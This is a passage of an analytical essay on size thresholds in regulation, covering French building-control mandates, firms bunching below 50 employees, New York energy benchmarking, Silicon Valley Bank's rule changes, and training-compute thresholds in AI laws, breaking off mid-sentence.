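The owner of a building above the 290-kilowatt threshold, whose €30,000 system would save €2,500 a year, is therefore exempt in France but must install it in Germany. The German owner would save €37,500 over 15 years, but at 5% interest those savings are worth only about €26,000 today, so the duty costs the owner around €4,000 before maintenance.

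That is a modest drawback for a rule that needs no studies, no competing quotes and no officials to check them. It is modest partly because the threshold is high, and few buildings with such large heating systems should fail a ten-year test. At a threshold of 70 kilowatts, more buildings would fail, and by wider margins, so the same rule would require more needless installations. A government that extends the duty to smaller buildings has a stronger reason to add an exemption than it had in 2018.

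### Penalties and inspections

Advizeo, which sells energy-management services, says the French rules on building controls specify no penalty for owners who fail to install them. Eficia, another supplier, said the 70-kilowatt rule was a new obligation without penalties and might not have the desired effect. The suppliers' statements that there is no penalty are fairly credible, because they would benefit if customers feared a fine.

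France relies heavily on the owner of the controls to arrange inspections. These must take place within two years of installation or of replacing a connected system, and otherwise at least every five years. Controls already in place on 8 April 2023 needed their first inspection before 1 January 2025. The inspector visits the site while the equipment is running, checks the meters and data records, and recommends better settings. The inspector sends the owner a report within a month.

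This arrangement can help a conscientious owner run a building better, but it does much less to find owners who have ignored the law, because only buildings with controls get these inspections. The payback exemption has the same gap. Inspectors are supposed to look at the payback study, but an owner who used the study to avoid installing controls has none to be inspected. An inspector does still visit such a building, because its boilers and air-conditioning remain subject to the ordinary inspections from which connected systems are exempt. But an inspection that the owner commissions is a weak substitute for the public supervision of exemptions that the Commission wants.

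France also accepts controls of Class C, the "standard" grade, one below the Class B in the Commission's guidance. France's energy-saving certificates subsidized only Classes A and B, so an owner who met only the legal minimum received nothing from them. The guide gives an example of €46,000 in aid for a building of 5,000 square meters, under a temporary bonus that ran to the end of 2023. That would have covered almost a third of the cost at the Commission's €30 per square meter.

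### How many French buildings have controls

Novabuild's *Les BACS comme un levier d’économies, de sobriété et de confort* (2025) reports the main French figures, which come from Gimelec, a trade association of electrical equipment makers, rather than the government. Of 187,000 non-residential sites in 2024, an estimated 15% had building controls. A site is one or more buildings that a single system could run.

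The count sorts sites by floor area, while the law uses kilowatts. The ministry treats 70 kilowatts as equivalent to about 1,000 square meters.

| Floor area (m²) | Approximate output (kW) | Sites with controls, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000–1,999 | 70–140 | 9% |
| 2,000–4,999 | 140–350 | 15% |
| 5,000–9,999 | 350–700 | 18% |
| 10,000–19,999 | 700–1,400 | 32% |
| Over 20,000 | over 1,400 | 84% |

On this conversion, nearly all sites above 5,000 square meters had to have controls by 1 January 2025. In the year before that deadline, fewer than one in five sites between 5,000 and 10,000 square meters had them. Large buildings often need less heating per square meter than small ones, so the conversion may overstate their output. Even if it doubles the true figure, sites between 10,000 and 20,000 square meters would still be above 290 kilowatts, and two thirds of them had no controls.

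Some of these owners may have had a valid exemption, and others may have installed controls in the last months before the deadline. Neither seems likely to explain most of the gap, because exemptions should be rarer among larger buildings and the overall share had been rising slowly, from 12% to 15% within the 2017–2024 period by Gimelec's figures. Novabuild describes the pace as very slow and far from the decree's objectives.

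The pattern by size also raises doubts about how much the mandate achieved. Sites above 20,000 square meters have the most to gain from controls and usually have professional managers, and many would probably have installed them without a law. If the legal duty were the main reason, the share of sites with controls should jump at around 290 kilowatts, or about 4,000 square meters. It rises only from 15% to 18% there, and the steep increase comes among much larger sites. The size bands are too coarse to settle the question, and figures from 2025 or later could differ.

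France extended the duty to smaller buildings before most owners of larger ones had complied. To meet the original 2027 date, coverage in the smallest group in the table would have had to rise from 9% to nearly all non-exempt buildings in about two years. Some delay was likely even without the argument over thermostats.

Novabuild also reports that owners run 45% of the installed systems badly. If that share is right, only about 8% of French sites had controls that were working as intended. Novabuild warns that poor management can lead an owner to abandon a system in less than five years, the longest permitted gap between routine inspections. French law requires owners to have the system checked periodically and to make sure its operator has been trained, but it lets owners decide the details of the checks.

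### The CEN checklist and self-declaration

The directive is hard to enforce because it requires capabilities, which an inspector can't see by looking at a boiler. To address this, the checklist that CEN published in February 2026 has the owner declare that the system complies and supply records, which an inspector then spot-checks.

The procedure begins by establishing rated output. The owner lists the heating and cooling equipment, and the inspector compares the list with the manufacturers' plates or the operating manual. CEN adds up the output of every heat generator in the building, including electric heaters in individual rooms. The result can differ from that of the French method. A 200-kilowatt heat pump and a separate 100-kilowatt boiler count as 300 kilowatts under the CEN checklist but 200 in France.

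The next check is how much of the building the controls cover. They should manage at least 80% each of the heating output, the cooling output and the electrical power of the ventilation. At least 80% of the floor area that people occupy continuously should have room controls connected to the central system. CEN recommends going on to the detailed checks only if controls cover the building to a considerable extent. A building well short of 80% is best read as non-compliant, although the checklist treats coverage as a condition for starting the verification, not as a finding on compliance.

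The detailed checks cover the directive's four required functions. For energy monitoring, the owner might supply a report comparing last month's daily consumption with the same month a year earlier. For fault detection, the owner supplies a log of alarms. Another item requires a record of equipment that someone has switched to manual operation, a common cause of waste when nobody switches it back. For several functions, the evidence is a screenshot showing that an operator can change a temperature or a schedule from a central screen.

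The inspector marks an item "yes" only if the owner has declared compliance, the records exist and the spot check confirms them. A single "no" means the system fails and the owner must improve it. This leaves less room for negotiation than a general duty to have effective controls.

Still, the owner supplies most of the evidence and nominates the three "representative rooms" whose data the inspector examines, so the owner could choose the three that work best. The checks mainly establish that the system can produce a report or send an alert. CEN also recommends naming a responsible person and tracking whether anyone corrects the faults, but it lists these recommendations in a separate column because the directive doesn't require them. A system could therefore pass every item and still be run badly, as 45% of those in France are.

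Self-declaration makes enforcement cheaper because an inspector with a prepared file can check more buildings in a day. It works best when people who make false declarations risk a penalty. The checklist is guidance, so penalties have to come from national law. A country without them gets a clearer definition of compliance but little more power to enforce it.

### Evidence on energy savings

French official sources give fairly consistent figures for the savings from controls. The payback formula uses 15%, and DREAL Nouvelle-Aquitaine gives a range of 10% to 20%. Novabuild gives an average of 15% to 25%, with savings of up to 56% in particular cases.

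Novabuild takes its figures from Cegibat, an information service of the French gas network operator GRDF. The figures draw on studies of schools and offices by public research bodies and industry groups, including Gimelec. Novabuild stresses that savings depend on how well the building ran beforehand and on how people design and operate the new controls. The 56% figure is therefore a poor guide to a typical building, since a site where the heating ran all weekend can save far more than one with a working timer.

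Europe-wide estimates rely more heavily on modeling. Politecnico di Milano's *Building Automation and Control Systems impact on EPC classes in Europe* (2024), carried out for eu.bac, estimated how far controls would improve buildings' energy ratings. The researchers started from a database of typical buildings, sorted by use, age and country, with consumption figures that come from models of each building type rather than from meters. They then assumed a bell-shaped spread of consumption around each average, applied expected savings from controls, and calculated how many buildings would move to a better rating.

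They found that controls would improve non-residential buildings by an average of 1.3 energy classes, at a cost of less than €7.50 per square meter. The first result assumes a level of savings, so it isn't evidence that controls deliver them. The €7.50 figure is half the lowest in DREAL Nouvelle-Aquitaine's range and a quarter of the €30 that eu.bac itself used in 2019. At €7.50, a building would not qualify for the French exemption if it spent more than €5 per square meter a year on energy. At €45, that threshold would be €30. The disagreement over cost therefore matters at least as much as the one over savings, which most estimates put between 10% and 25%.

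National estimates also assume that owners will use the controls properly. Novabuild reports that equipping every non-residential site in France would save 25 terawatt-hours a year, mostly with Class C controls. That is about 25 kilowatt-hours per square meter across almost a billion square meters of floor area, or 17% of the example building's consumption. If 45% of the new systems were run badly and saved nothing, the total would drop to about 14 terawatt-hours. This figure is pessimistic, because badly run systems probably save something, but it shows how much of the benefit depends on how owners run the systems.

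Meter readings from before and after installation would give better evidence if they were adjusted for weather and compared with readings from similar buildings without controls. France already requires owners to collect much of the data needed. Controls must record hourly energy use for each part of a building, and owners must keep monthly figures for five years. Many also report their consumption under a separate scheme, Éco Énergie Tertiaire, which requires large non-residential buildings to cut energy use by 40% by 2030. The government could match those reports to a register of installed controls and replace the 15% in its payback formula with a measured figure. It could also set a different figure for buildings just above 70 kilowatts if they turned out to save less.

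## How firms and legislators respond to size thresholds in other fields

French data on building controls group sites into bands too wide to show whether owners keep their heating plants just below 290 kilowatts. French employment records give each firm's exact headcount, so economists have used them to look for firms avoiding a threshold based on number of employees. Legislators have also changed existing thresholds. New York City halved the size at which buildings must report their energy use, and the US Congress raised the size at which banks automatically face stricter rules to five times its previous level.

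### Avoidance: French firms with 49 employees

French firms take on extra duties when they reach 50 employees, including duties on social dialogue, profit sharing and accounting (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022, *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*). Other rules begin at 10 and 20 employees, but Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen describe 50 as by far the most important threshold (*Size-based regulations and firm growth*).

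If firms avoid these duties, an unusually large number should have 49 employees. Economists call this bunching. They measure it by comparing the actual number of firms with 49 employees to the number expected without the law. Nobody can observe that second number, so they estimate it by fitting a smooth curve to the number of firms at sizes well away from the threshold and extending the curve to sizes near it.

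Firm sizes suit this method because they roughly follow a power law:

*N*(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(−*b*)

Here *N*(*n*) is the number of firms with *n* employees, and *C* and *b* are constants that the economist fits to the data. On logarithmic scales the curve is a straight line, so a break in it is easy to see. Suppose *C* is 1,000,000 and *b* is 2. The curve then predicts 416 firms with 49 employees and 400 with 50. If the actual counts are 600 and 200, there are 184 more firms than predicted at 49 and 200 fewer at 50. The economist has to leave the sizes around 50 out of the fit, because the excess at 49 would pull the curve upward and make the excess look smaller than it is.

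*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and van Reenen, 2016) used data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007. *Why small isn't always beautiful*, in Microeconomic Insights, shows that the French firm-size line breaks at 50 employees and the American one does not. The New Statesman, using an early draft of the 2016 paper, pointed out that more firms had 49 employees than had 45, and that the number of firms dropped steeply at 50. On the curve in the example, firms with 45 employees should outnumber those with 49 by 19%. If the true curve is similar, the count at 49 was at least 19% too high.

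The French line also stays lower at every size above 50, which suggests that the law imposes a cost per employee, since such a cost makes every firm above the threshold somewhat smaller. A one-time cost of crossing the threshold would deter firms close to 50 but hardly affect a firm of 500. Garicano and colleagues estimate that the duties cost firms the same as a 2.3% tax on labor.

A simplified model shows why such a small tax could matter. Suppose a firm's output grows with its headcount to the power 0.8, and the firm hires until another worker would cost more than they add. If labor costs rise by a fraction *t*, the ratio of its new headcount to its old one is

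(1 + *t*)^(−1/(1 − 0.8)) = 1.023^(−5) ≈ 0.89

The firm would employ about 11% fewer people, before any change in wages. Garicano and colleagues estimate that the French economy loses 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. In their model, workers lose the most and small firms gain.

In *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation*, Gourio and Roys (2012) model the same rules as a one-time cost on first reaching 50 employees plus a continuing payroll tax. In their model, a firm that has paid the one-time cost has less reason to shrink back below 50.

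Later work disputes whether the firms are really smaller. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, found the peak at 49 and the lower line above it in tax filings, where employers declare their own headcount. Both disappeared when they rebuilt each firm's headcount from individual workers' social security records. They conclude that a large proportion of employers manipulate the number they declare.

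A firm with 55 workers that declares 49 avoids the law without producing less. If most of the peak consists of such firms, the estimate of 3.4% of GDP is far too high, because it assumes that firms forgo hiring. There is some evidence that firms do hold back. ITIF (2021), a US think tank, summarizes a study by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen of more than 150,000 firms, which found that the rules reduced innovation, measured by patents, among firms just below 50 employees. A firm that only misreports its headcount has little reason to innovate less. Still, under-reporting seems to explain most of the peak better, because it accounts for the difference between the two sets of records.

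A cluster of firms just below a threshold therefore shows that some are avoiding the law, but not whether they have changed their business or only their paperwork. Only the social security records, not the employers' own declarations, could distinguish the two.

### A lower threshold: energy reporting in New York City

New York City's Local Law 84 of 2009 introduced annual benchmarking, in which owners measure a building's energy and water use and report it to the city. According to New York City (2013), the law applied to private buildings of more than 50,000 square feet (about 4,650 square meters) and to properties whose buildings together exceeded 100,000 square feet. New York City's *Benchmarking and Energy Efficiency Rating* says owners must file by 1 May each year through a federal online tool.

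In 2016 the city lowered the threshold for a single building to 25,000 square feet. The Urban Green Council, a nonprofit, reported that the original law covered almost 13,000 private properties and 2,350 city-owned ones, and it expected the change to add roughly 10,000 more.

That is about 77% more private properties, but a much smaller increase in floor area. If the added properties average 37,500 square feet and those already covered average 150,000, the city gets 77% more reports for 19% more floor space. A report takes about the same effort for a small building as for a large one, so it costs more per square foot for the small one. Suppose a report costs the owner $1,000 and energy costs $2.50 per square foot a year. The owner of the 37,500-square-foot building has to cut energy use by 1.1% to recover the cost of the report, compared with less than 0.3% for the owner of the 150,000-square-foot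 building.

According to the Urban Green Council, the city must help owners with benchmarking, and owners of the newly covered mid-size buildings avoid violations if they make a good-faith effort and ask for that help at least 60 days before the report is due. This is gentler than a penalty but stricter than the French payback exemption, because an owner has to try to comply before being excused. The city's help also moves some of the cost away from owners. The NYC Department of Buildings' *Local Law 133/16* (2018) excludes from its definition of a mid-size building any building that shares a tax lot with others if together they exceed 100,000 square feet, since the old law already covered that group.

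The evidence that benchmarking saves energy is weak. New York City reported that its largest buildings had cut their energy use and emissions since 2010, but it counted only buildings that had always complied. Owners who never miss a filing probably manage energy most carefully. The city also noted that its figures did not account for reductions caused by Hurricane Sandy. The result covers only buildings above 50,000 square feet, which have more energy to save per report than the buildings the city added later.

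The change in the threshold could provide a better test. Buildings of 45,000 and 55,000 square feet are much alike, but the larger ones started reporting years earlier. If reporting saves energy, metered energy use in the larger buildings should fall relative to the smaller ones during those years, and the gap should narrow after the smaller ones start reporting.

Being above the threshold has since become much more expensive. Most buildings larger than 25,000 square feet now also have to meet emissions limits that tighten over time under Local Law 97, according to New York City's *New Compliance Data Shows Impact of Local Law 97 to Improve Sustainability*. The 2016 change therefore mattered more than the extra annual form it required. Reporting gives a city the data it needs to set limits, and a later law can require buildings above the same threshold to act.

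### A higher threshold: Silicon Valley Bank

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress ordered the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to set stricter standards for banking groups with assets of $50 billion or more. These standards cover capital, which absorbs losses, and liquidity, the ability to pay out cash quickly. They also include stress tests, which estimate how a bank would fare in a severe downturn. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion but let the Federal Reserve apply the standards to banks above $100 billion. In 2019 the Federal Reserve adopted a "tailoring" rule that sorts large banks into four categories by size and other measures of risk.

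Silicon Valley Bank grew from $71 billion in assets to more than $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* describes how it failed. The bank had put much of its money into long-term securities, which lost value as interest rates rose, and 94% of its deposits were uninsured. On 8 March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion loss from selling securities. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, the day California's regulator closed it.

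The Federal Reserve then compared the rules the bank faced with those it would have faced without the changes of 2018 and 2019.

| Requirement | Actual rules | Earlier rules |
|---|---|---|
| Liquidity coverage ratio | did not apply | 100% required; the bank had 91% in December 2022 and 83% in February 2023 |
| Losses on securities available for sale | bank could leave them out, for a capital ratio of 12.1% | counted, for a capital ratio of 10.4% |
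| First supervisory stress test | 2024 | 2020 |
| Internal liquidity stress tests | every quarter | every month |

The liquidity coverage ratio divides a bank's easily sold assets by the cash it would expect to lose over 30 days of stress. The Federal Reserve estimated that the bank would have needed about $8 billion more of these assets in December 2022 and $14 billion more in February 2023. Yale researchers, as reported by Finadium, estimated a ratio of 75% and a shortfall of $18 billion for the end of 2022. The Federal Reserve's figure is probably closer because it uses the bank's confidential filings, while the researchers used public accounts.

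Under the earlier rules, the full ratio applied to banks with $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure, rather than at the $50 billion threshold. Silicon Valley Bank passed the foreign exposure level in 2020, but the Federal Reserve's own 2019 rule had removed that trigger. This supports the bill's defenders in the Senate, Mike Crapo and Mark Warner, who said the Federal Reserve could have made the bank meet the ratio if it had wanted to, as HuffPost reports. Todd Phillips of the Roosevelt Institute, a critic of the law, answered that Congress had set off a "vibe shift" by passing it.

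The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from its 2023 review give Phillips some support. Supervisors did not want to appear to impose large-bank standards early, and the rules gave the growing bank a long transition period. The Federal Reserve mainly blamed the bank's managers and directors, who had removed protections against rising interest rates. It concluded that stricter requirements might not have prevented the failure but would probably have made the bank more resilient.

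Others thought this overstated the 2018 law's role. Travis Hill, then vice chairman of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, said the law had "nothing to do" with the failure, according to regreport.info (2023). The American Action Forum, a think tank that opposes tighter bank rules, argued that the liquidity ratio would not have stopped the bank from taking too much interest-rate risk. It also cited Daniel Tarullo, who led bank regulation at the Federal Reserve under President Obama, as saying that undoing the 2018 changes would not have prevented the collapse.

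The numbers support this reply for the final days. A shortfall of $8 billion at a ratio of 91% implies that the ratio assumed about $87 billion of withdrawals over 30 days. A bank that fully met the requirement would have held about that much in easily sold assets, but its depositors had withdrawn or were about to withdraw more than $140 billion in two days. The earlier capital rule would have deducted $1.9 billion for losses on securities, although the bank's total unrealized losses exceeded its capital. A stress test might also have missed the danger, because the harshest scenario for 2022 assumed that interest rates would fall, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174*.

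The reply is less convincing for the year before. The bank's full liquidity ratio was just under 100% in March 2022 and fell to 73% that September. Under the earlier rules, the bank would have had to publish the ratio every quarter and correct the shortfall while it still had time to raise money calmly. It would have passed the reduced version of the ratio, due to apply from late 2023, in every month of that period. Nobody can know whether an earlier warning would have prevented the run, but the evidence doesn't justify saying that the rule change had "nothing to do" with it.

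Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, commissioned a second review from the advisory firm Starling, which reached a different conclusion about the supervisors. She presented its preliminary findings in September 2026. Starling found that supervisors knew or should have known of the bank's weaknesses by March 2022 but were afraid to act without certainty, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026). It also found that neither the 2018 changes nor any directive from Randal Quarles, the vice chair who oversaw those changes, had caused the delays.

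Senator Elizabeth Warren said the review appeared to "rewrite history". A June 2026 letter to Bowman, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), accuses Starling of a conflict of interest because Quarles chaired a report the firm had issued in April. The Federal Reserve had not released the full review when Bowman presented it, so outsiders could not check the reasoning. Even if Starling is right about why supervisors were slow, stricter rules would have required the bank to hold more liquid assets whatever its supervisors did.

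### Pressure to raise the level

The failure has not led regulators to lower the thresholds again. In March 2026 they proposed that certain large banks count unrealized losses on some securities in their capital, according to EIN Presswire's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework*. But ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026) reports that the same set of proposals would reduce capital requirements by 5.2% for the two categories of large banks that included Silicon Valley Bank. Michael Barr, who had overseen the 2023 review, cast the Federal Reserve board's only vote against the proposals.

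Other thresholds are rising or may soon rise. In December 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, proposed raising the threshold for its risk-management standards from $50 billion to $700 billion. This would reduce the number of covered banking organizations from 31 to five, according to Mondaq's *OCC Proposes Higher Threshold For Applying Heightened Standards*. Healthy banks below a certain size can be examined every 18 months instead of every 12, and a 2026 law raised that size limit from $3 billion to $6 billion, as Sheppard's *Federal Reserve Expands 18-Month Examination Cycle Eligibility For Banks Under $6 Billion* (2026) explains.

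Bowman also wants to adjust fixed-dollar thresholds every five years for inflation and economic growth. She argues that banks otherwise face heavier rules as the economy grows, even when their relative size and risk stay the same. The Federal Reserve was still developing the proposal on 1 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

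Her argument is sound but justifies much smaller increases than these. If the economy grew by 4% a year in dollar terms, a threshold of $50 billion set in 2010 would have reached about $68 billion by 2018. Silicon Valley Bank, with $71 billion in 2019, would have been above it. At 5% a year, the Comptroller's 2014 threshold of $50 billion would have reached about $86 billion by 2025, an eighth of the proposed $700 billion. The rest of each increase reflects a judgment that mid-size banks need less supervision, which regulators have to defend with evidence about those banks.

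The pressure to raise a threshold comes partly from firms between the old level and a proposed higher one, which know they would benefit and can lobby together. The depositors who might lose from weaker supervision don't know in advance which bank will fail. Owners facing a lower threshold have a similar advantage to these firms, and legislators can satisfy them without changing the level, by excusing honest attempts to comply, as New York did, or postponing the deadline, as France did for building controls.

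Lobbying to raise a threshold and avoiding it can substitute for each other. The Federal Reserve noted that, under the earlier rules, Silicon Valley Bank might have managed its size and foreign exposure to stay below the thresholds. A bank can slow its growth and a French employer can declare 49 workers, but the owner of a 30,000-square-foot building in New York cannot easily remove 5,000 square feet. Where the metric is hard to change or misreport, a firm that wants to escape the duty has to seek an exemption, a delay or a higher threshold. A regulator who finds no bunching just below a threshold should therefore check for exemption requests and lobbying before concluding that firms accept the rule.

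## Training compute as a legal trigger for AI rules

Most AI laws with a size threshold base it on training compute. The threshold is 10^25 operations in the EU and 10^26 in California, New York and South Korea. Regulators rely largely on firms' own calculations of this figure, as they do for headcount in France. In December 2026 Anthropic, a leading AI developer, disclosed that most of the models it had released that year were below 10^26, including some that had advanced the frontier.

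### How to estimate training compute

Developers divide a language model's training text into tokens, which are short pieces averaging about three quarters of a word. The model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. For a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, the standard estimate is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *C* is training compute in FLOP, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. Predicting a token takes two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

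| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Estimated compute | Thresholds passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | none |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Invented model | 1.5 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.8 × 10^26 | 10^25 and 10^26 |

Meta released both Llama models in 2024 and published their parameter and token counts. The training compute calculation for the larger one is 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12). Because the formula multiplies parameters by tokens, doubling both quadruples the compute.

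Many models use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only some of the model's parameters. Only those active parameters belong in the formula. If the invented model used 100 billion of its 1.5 trillion parameters on each token, its training compute would be 1.2 × 10^25, a fifteenth of the figure for a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token. A model's advertised size can therefore be a poor guide to which laws cover it.

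Someone who doesn't know the model's design can estimate compute from the hardware instead, by multiplying the number of chips, their maximum speed, the running time and the share of that speed they reach. With 20,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, a 100-day run at 40% of maximum speed comes to 6.9 × 10^25 operations. At 60% it comes to 1.04 × 10^26, above California's threshold. A cloud company knows how many chips it rented out and for how long, but may have to guess what share of their maximum speed they reached. Heim and Koessler recommend counting operations from the model's design, in line with guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

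The thresholds also count all operations equally, although chips work faster with less precise numbers. Commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov notes that Nvidia's Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, compared with about twice as fast for older chips. Two training runs with the same FLOP count can therefore differ greatly in cost.

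### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers pretraining, but developers now do a lot of training afterwards. Heim and Koessler reported in 2024 that fine-tuning usually used about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and about 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of.

Reinforcement learning can add much more. In this stage a model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Suppose a model with 400 billion active parameters generates 20 trillion tokens of attempts and is trained on a quarter of them. Generating the attempts takes 1.6 × 10^25 operations and training on them takes 1.2 × 10^25. The total is almost three times the EU threshold, excluding pretraining. A developer that counted only the training operations would report less than half of that total.

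Synthetic data, or training text written by another model, raises a similar problem. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act includes the computation used to generate it. California's definition lists the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but doesn't mention synthetic data.

The difference is greatest for distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from a larger "teacher". Suppose the hypothetical 1.5-trillion-parameter model generates 10 trillion tokens of text to train a 20-billion-parameter student.

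| What the count includes | Student's total compute |
|---|---|
| Student's own training | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Plus the teacher writing the text | 3.1 × 10^25 |
| Plus the teacher's own training | 2.1 × 10^26 |

The same student model is below both thresholds, between them or above both, depending on the counting rule. The formula alone gives the lowest total, and none of the three totals includes inference.

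### Who each law covers

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Compute level | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | duties for general-purpose models apply since August 2025 | over 10^25 | Commission can designate models below the level |
| California SB 53 | in force since January 2026 | over 10^26 | extra duties above $500 million in revenue |
| New York RAISE Act | takes effect 1 January 2027 | over 10^26 | extra duties at about $500 million in revenue |
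| South Korea AI Basic Act | in force since January 2026 | 10^26, set by decree | how advanced the system is and how seriously it could affect people |
| US Executive Order 14110 | revoked January 2025 | over 10^26 | lower level for models trained mainly on biological data |

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as having "systemic risk" if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that they do if the model was trained using more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, but can argue that its model is an exception.

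The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. It considers factors including the model's training data, benchmark results and number of users. Another factor is the model's impact on the market, which the act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. Considering the number of users partly answers the objection that training compute is the same however many people use a model. The EU has no revenue test, so the compute presumption applies to a small company that trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations just as it would to a large one.

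California's law has two tiers of developer. The Future of Privacy Forum's summary defines a frontier developer as one that has "trained or initiated the training" of a model above the compute threshold. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines affiliates by control, so a laboratory earning $50 million counts as large if a company earning $20 billion controls it. A minority investor's revenue counts only if the investor has control. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a developer whose revenue rose from $200 million in 2025 to $3 billion in 2026 would not count as large until 2027.

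New York's RAISE Act originally covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). To count as a large developer, a company had to have trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on compute for such models (JD Supra). In 2026 the legislature replaced this with California's $500 million revenue test (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

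The two original requirements for a model, on compute and cost, were nearly equivalent. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, 10^26 operations cost about $139 million. At $1.40 an hour they cost $97 million, so a model could meet the compute requirement but cost too little for the law to cover it. Dropping the cost test prevents falling computing prices from narrowing the law's coverage.

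The change to the developer test is harder to defend. A startup with almost no customers but $300 million from investors to spend on training would have been a large developer under the original act, but isn't under the final one. Although revenue is a reasonable sign of whether a company can afford to comply, it is a poor measure of how dangerous the company's models are, especially if the company uses its strongest model only internally and earns nothing from it directly.

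Under New York's final act, companies that only use, host, license or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from AEI, a US think tank.

South Korea's act leaves the compute figure to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10^26. To be covered, a system must also use the most advanced technology and have the potential to seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. These conditions narrow the law's coverage, whereas the EU's additional criteria can extend its rules to models below the compute threshold.

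The revoked US order was also broader because, besides models above 10^26 operations, it required reports on models above 10^23 if they were trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, and on large computing clusters, whatever their owners used them for. President Biden's officials evidently thought a biological model could be dangerous with a thousandth of the compute of a general one. Neither California nor the EU adopted a separate threshold for biology.

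Four invented developers show how far the European and American tests differ.

| Developer | Largest training run | Last year's revenue | EU | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search company | 4 × 10^25 | $20 billion | covered by presumption | not covered |
| Startup | 2 × 10^26 | $100 million | covered by presumption | frontier developer |
| Established laboratory | 2 × 10^26 | $5 billion | covered by presumption | large frontier developer |
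| Social media company | 8 × 10^24 | $5 billion | only if the Commission designates its model | not covered |

Even if the social media company's model had a hundred million users, the US state laws would not cover it, because revenue adds duties only for developers that have already passed the compute threshold.

### Models that other companies modify

Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes its parameters, and train it further. If a law counted all the compute used to train the resulting model, it would classify a student who spent $50 on fine-tuning as a frontier developer, but counting only the new compute would miss a company that made a powerful model much more dangerous at low cost.

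Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies another developer's model becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For a model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, the threshold is 10^25. The rule applies to each company separately, so four companies could each add 30% of the original compute in turn, more than doubling the total, without any of them becoming a provider.

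California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, set a fixed threshold for fine-tuning. Pistillo and colleagues explain that the bill would have covered a modified version of a covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. If a company fine-tuned the hypothetical 1.8 × 10^26-operation model using 4 × 10^25 operations, SB 1047 would have covered the result, provided the fine-tuning met the cost condition. The EU guidelines would require more than 6 × 10^25 operations.

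SB 53 does not create a separate category. Its definition of a frontier developer depends on the compute the developer itself has used or intends to use, so the company in this example is not covered. This protects small businesses well, but a powerful open-weight model can be passed on many times while only the original developer has duties under the law.

New York came closest to a rule for distillation. According to JD Supra, the RAISE Act as first signed covered a smaller model trained from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million, and California's SB 53 has no explicit equivalent. The final RAISE Act follows California's definition of covered models. At $2 per chip-hour, the student model in the earlier example would have cost less than $2 million to train, so the original clause would not have covered it unless the cost of generating its training text also counted.

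### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler, like Pistillo and colleagues, argue for compute as a first filter partly because a developer can estimate it in advance. The developer can test a model's abilities only once the model exists, and can count its users only after release.

The technical basis for this trigger is the scaling laws. Researchers have found that more compute lowers a model's loss, the error it makes in predicting text, in a fairly predictable way. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable. They also tend to attract more users who rely on them more heavily, so their failures can do more harm.

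Compute is also hard to avoid using. Pistillo and colleagues call it essential for training, and Heim and Koessler argue that a developer who cuts compute to escape a threshold generally gets a less capable model, which poses less risk. Unlike a French employer who declares 49 workers while employing 55, a developer who really trains with less compute gives something up to stay under the threshold.

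How much the developer gives up depends on how far it has to cut. Let effective compute be

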